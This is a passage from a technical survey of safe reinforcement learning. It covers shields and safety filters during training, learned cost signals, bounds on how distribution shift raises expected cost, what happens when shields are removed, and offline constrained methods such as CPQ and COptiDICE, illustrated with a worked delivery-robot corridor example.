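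Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that collecting the data first ignores safety during the collection, a problem shown in the last column of the table. They instead build the shield while the agent trains. The designer must know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. The algorithm counts transitions, estimates a range for each probability and recalculates the shield as the ranges narrow.

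Early in training, the ranges are wide, and the designer has to decide how to treat them. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30%, with a limit of 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. The robust shield may block so much that the agent never collects the data that would show which actions are safe. The optimistic shield lets the agent keep learning, but early on it may block very little, allowing the failures it was supposed to prevent.

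Their shield also checks each action separately, without counting the risk that the agent has already taken. With a limit of 0.04, it would eventually block the fast corridor, as a step-by-step limit does. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows the actions closest to the safest one available, so it can't rule out violations.

### Whether safe training lowers the final reward

Researchers often assume that an agent kept safe during training will end up with a lower reward, partly because its search is narrower. Zhao and colleagues also point to safety layers, which distort the reward signal by changing the agent's actions.

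*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss isn't inevitable. The paper studies tasks in which failure must never happen, and defines a perfect safety filter as one that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever afterwards.

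Treating the filter as part of the environment makes the result clear. The filter makes every executed action safe, so no filtered policy can outperform the best safe policy. It leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still learn that policy. The best filtered reward therefore equals the best safe reward. The filtered environment is an ordinary MDP without constraints, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges here too. If it comes within ε of the best filtered reward, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe reward.

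The theorem requires that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can avoid failure, and that the environment doesn't change over time. The same filter must stay on when the policy is in use. If a filter is too cautious, the proof no longer applies. For example, if the tank uses the least energy at 85 litres but its filter blocks filling above 80, the agent can never reach the best level, however long it trains.

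The theorem also compares the agent only with policies that never fail. Suppose the slow corridor had no collisions and the fast one still had a collision rate of 0.10. A perfect filter would force the robot to take the slow corridor every time, for a reward of 6, and no collision-free policy could do better. But an owner who accepted 0.04 collisions per trip could let the robot take the fast corridor 40% of the time, for a reward of 7.6. Banning collisions outright therefore lowers the reward by 1.6, even if the ban isn't enforced during training.

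Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task, the car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it drove quickly around a circle inside a wall. They first trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and a neural network to predict whether a state was safe. One filter relied on this prediction. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop.

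Over five training runs per task, the agent whose filter simulated each stop had no violations. The agent whose filter used predictions had some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended at each violation. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the two baselines' final reward. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned the most reward, probably because driving fast near a wall often leads to crashes, and the filter kept the agent from wasting time on them.

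These results contradict the claim that safe training always lowers the final reward. However, safe training still required a simulator to train the fallback policy, and the better filter used one again at every step. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, so they leave out any crashes that occurred while the fallback policy was learning.

### When the cost signal is wrong or missing

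A cost function can record harm accurately and still be a poor training signal. Zhao and colleagues describe AutoCost, a 2023 method by He and colleagues, who observed that CPO and Lagrangian methods often fail to reach zero violations even with a cost budget of zero. They attributed much of the problem to the cost function. For example, a cost that appears only at the moment of collision does not directly penalize a robot for driving too close to a wall.

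AutoCost uses an evolutionary search to find a better cost function, with each candidate represented as a small neural network. Agents trained with the resulting costs performed well and had no violations after convergence. Such a search must score candidates by the violations they lead to, so it can improve the cost signal but can't discover harms that aren't already counted as violations.

Sometimes people can recognise an unsafe run without being able to write down a cost or a budget. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, learn both from whole trajectories that carry a single label, safe or unsafe. Their model estimates the probability that a trajectory is safe as a product of one factor per step:

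P(safe) = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_T

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 means the step did no harm, and a low factor means it used up much of the remaining safety. Taking −ln f_t turns each factor into a penalty that adds up over time, so an ordinary primal-dual method can use it. For example, factors of 1, 0.99 and 0.5 give penalties of 0, 0.01 and 0.69.

The budget comes from the share of runs that must be safe, which Low and Kumar set at 90%. They require the average total cost to be at most −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this guarantees that at least 90% of runs are safe (ignoring discounting). It doesn't limit how bad the unsafe runs are, so the constraint differs from a cap on expected harm.

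Low and Kumar tested the method, TraCeS, on 12 simulated robot tasks with a hidden cost budget of 25. Its average final cost was within the budget on all 12. A Lagrangian method, which was given the true cost and budget, exceeded the budget on three of the eight tasks in their main comparison.

| Task | Reward with known cost | Reward with TraCeS | Cost with known cost | Cost with TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
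| PointCircle2 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 29.1 | 19.8 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 28.3 | 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 | 2,885 | 14.4 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2,373 | 2.1 | 22.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 2,211 | 10.3 | 24.1 |

TraCeS lost little reward on the circle tasks but 13% to 21% on the last three tasks shown. Its cost on Walker2d averaged 24.1 across eight training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so some of those runs probably ended over budget.

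On the eight tasks, the method used between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled trajectories on average. A script with access to the true cost supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when human labellers disagree or miss a violation. Low and Kumar also trained the safety model to about 95% accuracy on existing data before the agent started learning. Like any method that learns from examples of unsafe behaviour, the method needs someone to have produced those examples.

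### Where 700 collisions are affordable

Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 trips during training and takes the fast corridor on two thirds of them. It averages 0.07 collisions per trip, so the owner should expect 700 collisions. The budget would have allowed 400. At 100 trips a day, training takes 100 days, with an average of seven collisions a day.

Those collisions use only computing time in a simulator, but they might require 700 minor repairs in an empty warehouse, and any one of them could injure a patient in a hospital. The end-of-training criterion does not distinguish between these cases because it applies only to the final policy.

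Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety after convergence suits tasks in which a policy is unlikely to do harm early in training and becomes riskier as it gets more skilled. For example, a legged robot that can barely stand can't run into anyone. The corridor robot's task is different, because the robot can take the fast corridor on its first trip.

Training-time methods also often rely on a setting where failures do little harm. The backup policy of Wendl and colleagues can come from a simulator, as the fallback policy of Oh and colleagues did. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needs recorded transitions, and 1,000 real trips in each corridor would already include about 110 collisions. The water-tank shield avoids this because it is based on the engineering limits of a pump and a valve. Without such limits, a hospital would need a simulator, and the trained policy's safety would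 depend on the simulator's accuracy.

Moving training to a simulator doesn't prevent every real collision, because the owner still has to test the policy in the building. In the 192-trip test that allows up to three collisions, the always-slow policy would cause about two and the one-in-three policy about eight.

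## How a change in the states and actions visited breaks the constraint

A policy that meets its budget in training can exceed it in use, even if the policy stays the same and neither corridor becomes more dangerous. The budget limits an average over the state-action distribution that the policy produced in its training environment. If the robot later meets different situations, or picks different actions in the same situations, the average changes.

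### How much harm a shift can add

Write d_π for the state-action distribution in training and d′_π for the one in use. Since J_C = ⟨c, d_π⟩ / (1 − γ), the change in expected cost is

J_C′ − J_C = ⟨c, d′_π − d_π⟩ / (1 − γ).

Some pairs of state and action become more common and others less common. Both distributions sum to one, so the total gained equals the total lost. This amount is the total variation distance:

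TV(d_π, d′_π) = ½ Σ_(s,a) |d′_π(s, a) − d_π(s, a)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If costs lie between 0 and c_max, the worst case moves this share from pairs that cost nothing to pairs that cost c_max. Therefore

J_C′ ≤ J_C + c_max TV(d_π, d′_π) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, a shift of 0.05 can add as much as 5 units of cost. At that discount, the owner's limit of 0.04 collisions per trip allows a total of 4, so changing one twentieth of what the robot does could add more than the entire amount allowed.

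*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) proves a similar bound for agents that learn by copying a demonstrator. If the total variation distance is at most ε, the total cost over T steps changes by at most 2εT times the largest cost. The number of steps replaces 1/(1 − γ), and the factor of 2 allows for negative costs.

Total variation doesn't account for how dangerous the newly common state-action pairs are. Another measure is C, the largest factor by which any pair becomes more common. Expected cost can rise to at most C times its old value, which is a much tighter limit than total variation gives when harm is rare and C is close to 1. But C is infinite if the policy reaches even one state that never occurred in training. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) assumes a finite constant of this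 kind to bound the chance that robots collide after training.

### A more crowded building

Suppose the fast corridor has a collision rate of 0.05 when it is empty and 0.25 when it is crowded, while the slow corridor stays at 0.01. If 25% of training trips are crowded, the fast corridor's average is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10, as before. The one-in-three policy, which ignores crowding, meets its budget of 0.04.

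Then visiting hours change, and 75% of trips are crowded. The fast corridor now averages 0.20, and the robot averages 0.20/3 + 0.02/3 = 0.073 collisions per trip. The risk in each situation is the same as in training, and only the mix of situations has changed. (If the floor became slippery, the risks themselves would change, which is the usual difficulty in moving from a simulator to a real building.)

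The total variation distance here is 0.5 and the largest cost is 0.25, so the bound allows an increase of 0.125 per trip. The actual increase is 0.033, partly because the robot still takes the slow corridor on most crowded trips. Crowded trips have become three times as common, so the bound based on C limits the cost to 0.12.

A robot that can see the crowd should take the fast corridor when it is empty and the slow one otherwise. With 25% of trips crowded, this policy also has a cost of exactly 0.04, and it earns 9 per trip instead of 7.33. It responds to a shift in the opposite way from the other policy.

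| Share of trips that are crowded | Collisions per trip, ignoring crowds | Collisions per trip, avoiding crowds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 25% (training) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.030 |
| 75% | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 0.090 | 0.010 |

The crowd-avoiding robot goes over budget when the building empties, because it then uses the fast corridor on every trip. An owner who tested it only with larger crowds would miss this.

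*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a linear upper bound for such shifts. If the environment and its costs change smoothly with some measurable context, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most α + Lδ, where α is the original probability, δ is the size of the shift and L is the sensitivity to it. The paper only sketches the proof, and a designer would need to know L to use the bound. For the robot that ignores crowds, L is 0.067, and the bound gives the correct value, 0.073.

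A designer who expects at most 75% of trips to be crowded could train for that level from the start. The robot that ignores crowds would then take the fast corridor on 16% of trips and earn 6.63. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes generating new constraints from a forecast of the context, because the usual formulations assume that the original constraints remain valid after deployment.

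A new task is a larger shift. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) handles it by combining the two standards of safety. The agent first trains on many tasks, for instance in simulators, where it may violate the constraints. When it then meets an unseen task in the real world, it has to explore safely while it adapts. The delivery robot could crash in simulated buildings during training, but it would have to stay within its limits while learning to navigate a real building.

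### Switching off the policy's randomness

Engineers often train a policy that samples its actions from a probability distribution, then deploy a greedy version that always takes the most likely action. If the owner's budget were 0.07 collisions per trip, the best policy would take the fast corridor on two out of three trips. Its greedy version would always take it and average 0.10 collisions per trip, 43% over budget.

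With the original budget of 0.04, the greedy version always takes the slow corridor instead. It switches to the other corridor when the budget rises above 0.055, the point at which the best policy takes each corridor half the time. Just above that point, making the policy greedy nearly doubles the collision rate.

In longer tasks, a much smaller change in behaviour can have a large effect, because one different action can lead to different states from then on. Suppose two policies disagree with probability at most ε at each step, and run them side by side so that they stay together until they first disagree. By step t, counting from zero, they have separated with probability at most (t + 1)ε. Averaging this over the discounted steps gives

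TV(d_π, d′_π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ),

so the cost can rise by up to c_max ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, a policy that acts differently on one step in 2,000 can produce the shift of 0.05 that adds up to 5 units of cost.

When actions are continuous, such as speeds, the deterministic version of a policy usually takes the mean action, without the random variation around it. Gadipudi and colleagues deploy their robots this way, but they also train the mean action directly to match safe actions, so they train the same action that the robot carries out.

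### Taking away a shield

Suppose that during training a supervisor vetoes two out of three of the robot's requests for the fast corridor and sends it through the slow one instead. The robot earns the most by requesting the fast corridor every time, because this lets it use that corridor on one trip in three. It averages 0.04 collisions per trip during training, but the same policy averages 0.10 without the supervisor, when the robot takes the fast corridor on every trip.

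Wagener, Boots and Cheng addressed this problem in 2021 with an algorithm called SAILR. It compares the risk of a proposed action with that of a cautious backup policy. If the action is riskier by more than a small allowance, η, the backup takes over. For the learner, the episode ends there with a reward of −1, which discourages it from proposing such actions.

The argument for removing the intervention starts from the runs in which the policy fails on its own. In some, it never proposes an action that the rule would have blocked, and these runs are at least as likely with the intervention in place. In all the others, it proposes a blocked action at some point. Hence

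failure rate alone ≤ failure rate with intervention + probability of triggering it.

The penalty keeps the last term small. Wagener and colleagues prove that if the policy's score in the penalised task is within ε of the best, the discounted probability of triggering the intervention is at most ε. The failure rate with intervention is at most the backup's estimated failure rate plus (η + σ)/(1 − γ), where σ accounts for errors in the risk estimates. With γ = 0.99, an allowance η of 0.001 at each step can therefore add 0.1 to the failure rate.

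This guarantee holds only for the starting states used in training, because the backup only has to be safe when it starts from those states. It also requires the rule to leave at least one permitted action in every state. Wagener and colleagues give an example in which a move earns 1 point but leads to a state where the rule blocks the only action. With γ = 0.9, the later penalty of 1 is discounted to 0.9, so the learner gains 0.1 by making the move. Without the intervention, the learner directly enters the unsafe state.

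Something similar probably happened in an experiment by Wagener and colleagues. A simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One rule predicted the height after the next action and reset the robot if the prediction was too close to the limit. The robot never violated the constraint during training but was consistently unsafe once the resets stopped. Wagener and colleagues suggest that the rule sometimes left no permitted action. A second rule planned several steps ahead, and the policies trained with it stayed safe after it was removed.

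*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) penalises the size of each correction instead of ending the episode. Its "safety guide" finds the action distribution that keeps the system safe and is closest to the policy's own, and the policy loses reward in proportion to the difference. The paper proves that the best policy under this penalty needs no correction in any state it visits, apart from states with zero probability. The result doesn't cover states that the policy would reach only from a new starting point.

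In a test of the method, a simulated quadrotor earned reward for hovering close to the ground. It had no violations in a million training steps, and it still completed its full 250-step episodes without the guide. However, the reported results cover only the best five of ten training runs, and the guide needed a known, linear model of the quadrotor.

In a 2026 test without such measures, Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams of robots to reach their goals while a central filter, based on barrier functions, corrected any action that could cause a collision. After they removed the filter, the policies trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes.

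They identify two causes. The filter corrects many different proposed actions to the same safe action, so the learner can come to rate a dangerous proposal as highly as the safe action that replaced it. The filter also keeps robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contains few examples of how to get out of one.

Their own method learns only from the actions the robots carried out. It also generates artificial near-collision states, uses the filter to compute the right action in each, and trains the policy to copy those actions. These states exist only in calculation, so no robot has to enter them.

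The new policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter when each robot saw only its surroundings. By the 3/n rule, the pooled collision rate could still be as high as 0.17%. Policies trained with an earlier method, which rewards them for respecting the filter's limits, collided in up to 44% of episodes in the same tests. The new policies were less reliable when each robot saw the whole scene, colliding in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

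Gadipudi and colleagues also tested larger teams, a change that resembles the crowding problem. A policy trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. They ran it with up to 20 robots, but don't claim that it remained collision-free at that size.

### Adding a safety layer after training

A designer may instead train a policy without a safety layer and add one at deployment to correct the policy's actions. Training then takes less computation, but the layer can push the policy into states where it has not learned how to act.

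Geiger and Straehle construct an example with a simulated driver. During training, the driver occasionally drifts into an unsafe state but learns to recover from it. The added layer blocks the unsafe state and sends the car to the side strip instead. The driver has no experience of the side strip, so it stays there for the rest of the journey.

If the driver drifts with probability 0.001 at each step, it spends about 5 steps of a 100-step journey stuck on the side strip, and about 19 steps of a 200-step journey. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the error, which measures how far the driving departs from the demonstrator's. Geiger and Straehle prove that this quadratic growth is the worst case when the layer is added only at deployment, and that the error grows linearly when the driver is trained with the layer. The layer still prevents collisions in both cases.

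The difference between training with the layer and adding it later was much smaller in the experiment on recorded highway traffic. The imitators crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of runs without a layer and in none with one, whether it was present during training or added later. Their average distance from the human driver's path was 0.57 to 0.60 when trained with the layer and 0.59 to 0.60 when it was added later. These distances were measured over only four seconds of driving, which leaves little time for errors to build up.

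Newer tests show that the result depends on how well the filter predicts what will happen. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a filter to trained robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. When the filter predicted the outcome of each action with an exact simulator, which a robot in a real building does not have, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. At most seven episodes in each combination went from safe to unsafe.

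*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tested filters that rely on a learned model. One of the policies was trained without a filter on 200 safe demonstrations.

| Filter added at deployment | Safe success | Failure | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Learned filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Learned filter that accounts for uncertainty | 57% | 15% | 28% |

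The plain learned filter made the policy trained on demonstrations fail more often, though it reduced failures from 41% to 30% for one trained by reinforcement learning. Accounting for the model's uncertainty cut failures sharply for both policies, but most of the failures avoided by the policy trained on demonstrations became unfinished tasks.

Oh and colleagues describe another problem from earlier studies. A policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep attempting the same unsafe action, so the robot switches back and forth between the policy's action and the filter's. Two other papers train the policy through the filter and keep the filter on after training. In *FAITH* (2026), this lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter during and after training "critical" because the policy learns strategies that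 avoid unnecessary overrides.

### Limits that hold in every state

Whether a policy meets a limit on average cost depends on how often each state occurs. Limiting the expected cost in every state removes this dependence, as long as the robot stays among the states that the limit covers. If the policy's expected cost is at most k in each of those states, its average cost is at most k for any mix of them.

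The crowd-avoiding robot never takes a corridor with a collision risk above 0.05, so its owner can promise at most 0.05 collisions per trip, however crowded the building becomes. The promise of 0.04 holds only while at least 25% of trips are crowded. To promise 0.04 for any mix of crowded and uncrowded trips, the owner could apply that limit to every choice of corridor, but the robot would then always take the slow corridor and earn 6 instead of 9.

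Small errors can also have less effect on this kind of limit. The filter used by Gadipudi and colleagues limits a robot's speed towards an obstacle to α times its distance from the edge of a safety margin. Suppose α is 2 per second and the policy exceeds the permitted speed by up to 0.1 metres per second. Once the robot is 0.05 metres past the edge, the rule requires it to retreat at 0.1 metres per second, so even with the largest error it gets no closer to the obstacle. It therefore never goes more than 0.05 metres into the margin, however long the task lasts. This proof covers robots that control their velocity directly, and it requires the policy's error to stay small in every state it meets in use.

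Being safe throughout training doesn't by itself protect a robot from a shift. Even if every policy during training had met the 0.04 budget with 25% of trips crowded, the final one-in-three policy would still average 0.073 collisions with 75% crowded. A training-time method does better if it checks every state and its filter stays on. The guarantee of Oh and colleagues holds from any starting state where the agent can still avoid failure, so a new mix of those states doesn't affect it. The guarantee can fail if the agent starts outside that set or the filter misjudges an unfamiliar state.

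Safe training can even be a disadvantage if the filter is removed, because the agent has encountered so little danger. *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary experience in its training data so that the filter can still detect danger as the policy changes. An end-of-training method normally collects such experience anyway, although its early violations may come from states that the final policy no longer visits.

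## Learning about safety from data that another policy collected

An algorithm often has to evaluate one policy using data that another collected. It may reuse trips from earlier in training, or it may have only the records of a more cautious robot. Either way, it has to estimate the cost of actions that rarely appear in the data.

### How a cost critic goes wrong

In many deep learning methods, the cost critic is a neural network, written Q_C(s, a), that predicts the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. The algorithm usually trains the critic by bootstrapping, which means that the critic's own prediction for the next state stands in for everything that happens later. If an action cost c and led to state s′, the training target for Q_C(s, a) is

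c + γ Q_C(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′.

The data supplies s, a, c and s′, but a′ comes from the current policy, and the data may contain no examples of it. If it contains none, the network extrapolates an estimate from other actions, and no recorded cost corrects it.

Errors also spread to actions that the data covers well. Suppose the delivery robot makes repeated trips with γ = 0.9 and takes the fast corridor one time in three. The correct values are 0.46 for the fast corridor and 0.37 for the slow one. If the data has only ten fast trips, all without a collision, a critic that fits the data will give the slow corridor a value of about 0.07. Even thousands of slow trips wouldn't fix this, because each target includes the critic's estimate for later trips through the fast corridor, and that estimate is too low.

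Policy improvement makes the problem worse by favouring actions with low estimated costs, including those whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose the building had five fast corridors, each with a collision rate of 0.10 and ten recorded trips. There is an 88% chance that at least one would have no recorded collisions, and the improved policy would choose that one. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem with rewards, where the policy favours actions whose reward is overestimated. They note that an agent that can interact with its environment can correct such errors by observing what happens. The robot would have to collide to correct its cost estimates this way.

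### Reweighting a cautious robot's trips

Importance weighting estimates a new policy's cost without a critic. It multiplies each recorded cost by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

Suppose a cautious robot took the fast corridor on 10 of 200 trips, or 5%, and the owner wants to estimate collisions per trip under the one-in-three policy. Each fast trip gets a weight of (1/3)/0.05 = 6.67, and each slow trip gets (2/3)/0.95 = 0.70. A single collision in the fast corridor adds 6.67/200 = 0.033 to the estimate, which is most of the 0.04 budget. The table assumes an average number of collisions in the slow corridor.

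| Fast-corridor collisions in the data | Probability | Estimated collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.073 |
| 3 or more | 0.07 | At least 0.107 |

The estimate is correct on average, but with probability 0.35 the data contains no fast-corridor collisions, and the policy looks about six times safer than it is. The always-fast policy is then estimated to cause no collisions, so an algorithm that relies on the estimate will choose it, and the robot will average 0.10 collisions per trip.

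The estimate gets more precise only slowly as data is added. The owner would need about 13,000 of the cautious robot's trips to bring the standard error down to 0.004, a tenth of the budget. Running the one-in-three policy itself would give the same precision in 2,400 trips.

Longer tasks are much harder, because the weights multiply. If an episode contains five such choices, taking the fast trip every time gives it a weight of about 13,000, and the cautious robot produces such an episode only three times in ten million. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) describes importance weighting as unbiased but often high in variance.

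### The safety paradox

The same shortage of data can develop during ordinary training. In 1,000 trips, a robot that always takes the fast corridor collides there about 100 times, which gives an estimate of the corridor's risk with a standard error of 9% of the true value. A robot that takes the fast corridor on 5% of trips collides there about five times, which raises the standard error to 42%.

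Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so the estimate of what is safe gets worse and the policy may become less safe again. They study tasks that allow no violations and estimate the danger of a state as

F(s) = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is close to 1 if a violation is imminent and 0 if one never happens.

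Their first theorem covers states from which the policy eventually causes a violation. If the algorithm averages γ^N over K independent runs, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. Their second theorem says that, under certain assumptions, a safer policy has a larger σ. "Safer" here means less likely to move closer to a violation at each step. A safer policy also has a larger μ, so both terms of the bound grow.

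One of the paper's examples is a random walk. Suppose the robot starts ten steps from a wall and each move takes it one step closer or one step away. The table uses γ = 0.99, K = 100 and a corrected variance. For a walk of L independent stages, the paper's appendix multiplies the variance of one stage by L², but the factor should be L. The correction doesn't change the direction of the result.

| Chance of moving closer | Mean steps to collision | Standard deviation | Bound on error | Actual average error |
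|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.3% | About 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 34.6 | 24% | About 2% |

The actual error grows about tenfold, while the bound grows nearly seventyfold. The actual error shrinks as K increases, but the second term of the bound doesn't, so a rising bound is only weak evidence of a rising error. The second theorem also requires both policies to move closer to a violation at least half the time, so it doesn't apply to a policy that usually steers away from danger.

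### A second policy that looks for violations

Yang and colleagues respond by training a second policy to cause violations. Their algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), works as follows:

1. The main policy collects data while the algorithm tracks the share of states it judges safe.
2. When that share exceeds 95%, the second policy starts collecting half of the data.
3. Importance weights correct for the difference between the two policies.
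4. The main policy learns to earn reward where it is safe and to reduce danger elsewhere. The second policy learns to maximise danger while staying within a set KL divergence of the main one.

The divergence limit keeps the weights usable. Each weight is a product of probability ratios along the path to a state, and if the policies differ too much, the product shrinks towards zero.

FDPI was tested on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of two million steps each and a cost limit of zero. Every method collected the same total number of samples. FDPI had the lowest average cost of the nine methods in the main comparison and almost tied for the highest return with a version of FDPI without the second policy. The table shows violating steps per episode, then return, over the last tenth of training. SAC-Lagrangian is a primal-dual version of soft actor-critic.

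| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Without second policy | FDPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.09 / 14.7 | 0.61 / 26.5 | 0.09 / 25.8 |
| PointPush | 2.27 / 14.5 | 0.78 / 19.1 | 0.44 / 22.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 / 2,784 | 0.00 / 2,809 | 0.00 / 2,832 |
| Hopper | 84.4 / 1,585 | 2.23 / 2,948 | 0.33 / 3,119 |
| Walker2d | 0.00 / 2,681 | 0.01 / 2,787 | 0.00 / 2,620 |
| Humanoid | 0.10 / 5,213 | 0.09 / 5,351 | 0.01 / 5,270 |

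Comparing with the middle column shows the effect of the second policy alone. The second policy helped most on PointGoal and Hopper, and made little difference on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where violations were already close to zero. On PointPush, results varied too much between runs to tell which version did better.

Other measurements support the explanation. In most tasks, the stored data contained about ten times as many violations with the second policy as without it. Yang and colleagues also measured the estimation error directly on four tasks, and the errors with FDPI were clustered much more tightly around zero.

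Too much danger-seeking is harmful. Doubling the permitted divergence raised the average cost over eight tasks, measured relative to an unconstrained algorithm, from 0.003 to 0.060. The return on one task, CarPush, fell almost to zero.

Because of these deliberate violations, FDPI suits only end-of-training safety, and Yang and colleagues designed it for simulators.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

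Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from existing data, so training causes no harm beyond what happened during data collection. For the cautious robot, that means about three collisions, on average, in its 200 trips. But the algorithm can't send the robot down the fast corridor to check an estimate, so nothing corrects the mismatch between the data and the new policy.

Le and colleagues adapted the primal-dual method to this setting. In each round, the algorithm uses the data to find the best policy for the current constraint weights. It then estimates that policy's constraint costs with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a cost critic by repeated regression on bootstrapped targets. Finally, it uses these estimates to adjust the weights.

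The algorithm stops when further changes to the policy or the weights would bring little estimated gain. It returns a mixture of all the policies, so its guarantee has the same weakness as other guarantees for the average iterate.

In one test, an agent crossed a grid of 64 squares while avoiding holes. The data came from 5,000 runs of an imperfect policy, and the limit was about three quarters of that policy's safety cost. The learned policy met the limit throughout the reported tests and reached the goal about as reliably as an agent trained online without the constraint. In a second test, an agent learned to drive a racing car from images, with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The agent broke the braking limit in the first few rounds, but the final mixture of policies met both limits.

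### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

A simple way to avoid relying on bad estimates is to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. Xu and colleagues point out that if the data includes unsafe behaviour, staying close means copying it. Removing the unsafe trajectories also removes some of the most rewarding actions, which might be safe when combined with different actions.

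Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A generative model of the data flags actions that the data-collecting policy was unlikely to take, and training raises their estimated cost to about 1.5 times the limit. The reward critic then counts no value from future actions whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, and the policy learns to avoid them.

Because CPQ compares each action's cost with the whole budget, it works like a limit on each step. With accurate estimates, the corridor robot would always take the slow corridor. If the ten fast trips had no collisions and the model classified them as familiar, the robot would always take the fast one.

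### Correcting the state-action distribution

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, avoid a separate cost critic by working with the state-action distribution. Their algorithm learns a correction,

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a)/d_D(s, a),

where d_D is the distribution in the dataset. The estimated cost is the average of w × c over the data. Each pair of state and action has a single ratio, so the weights don't multiply along an episode. If the robot returns to the same fork five times, each fast trip still has a weight of 6.67. The algorithm also penalises distributions that stray far from the data.

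Lee and colleagues explain that errors in estimating cost matter more than errors in estimating reward. The algorithm may only need to know which actions earn more than others to improve a policy, but it needs the actual size of the cost to stay within a limit. Their first version used the plain cost estimate, and its policy often exceeded the limit when they ran it.

COptiDICE therefore constrains an upper estimate of the policy's cost. It reweights the recorded samples to make the estimated cost as high as possible, while staying within a set KL divergence of the original data. This accounts for some of the uncertainty, but reweighting can't add collisions that the data doesn't contain. If the ten fast trips had no collisions, the upper estimate for the always-fast policy is still zero.

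The COptiDICE paper tested its method on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data-collecting policy had a cost of 0.09, staying close to it helped several methods meet the limit. When that policy's cost was 0.11, COptiDICE generally met the limit, while all the other methods broke it severely. COptiDICE gave up some reward when data was scarce.

Later variants of this approach earned more reward by simplifying the training objective. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes the cost estimate invalid. The variants learn how much more often the new policy takes an action in a given state than the data-collecting policy did, but not how much more often it reaches that state.

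Suppose all collisions happen at the far end of a corridor, where the robot has only one possible action. Every policy takes that action, so the simplified correction there is always 1. The estimated collision rate is therefore 0.0145, the cautious robot's rate, for every policy. Even the always-fast policy would appear to meet the budget. Kim and colleagues' algorithm, CORSDICE, fixes this by solving a second problem to find the missing state ratios.

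### Latent safety constraints and benchmark results

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, a method that first learns a cautious policy and then searches near it for higher reward. A generative model learns to reproduce recorded actions, with more weight on those that a cost critic estimates to be safer. The model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an action, and typical codes produce actions that the critic estimates to be safe. A second network then chooses the code that earns the most reward within a small range around the most typical values. LSPC still depends on the critic to identify which recorded actions are safe.

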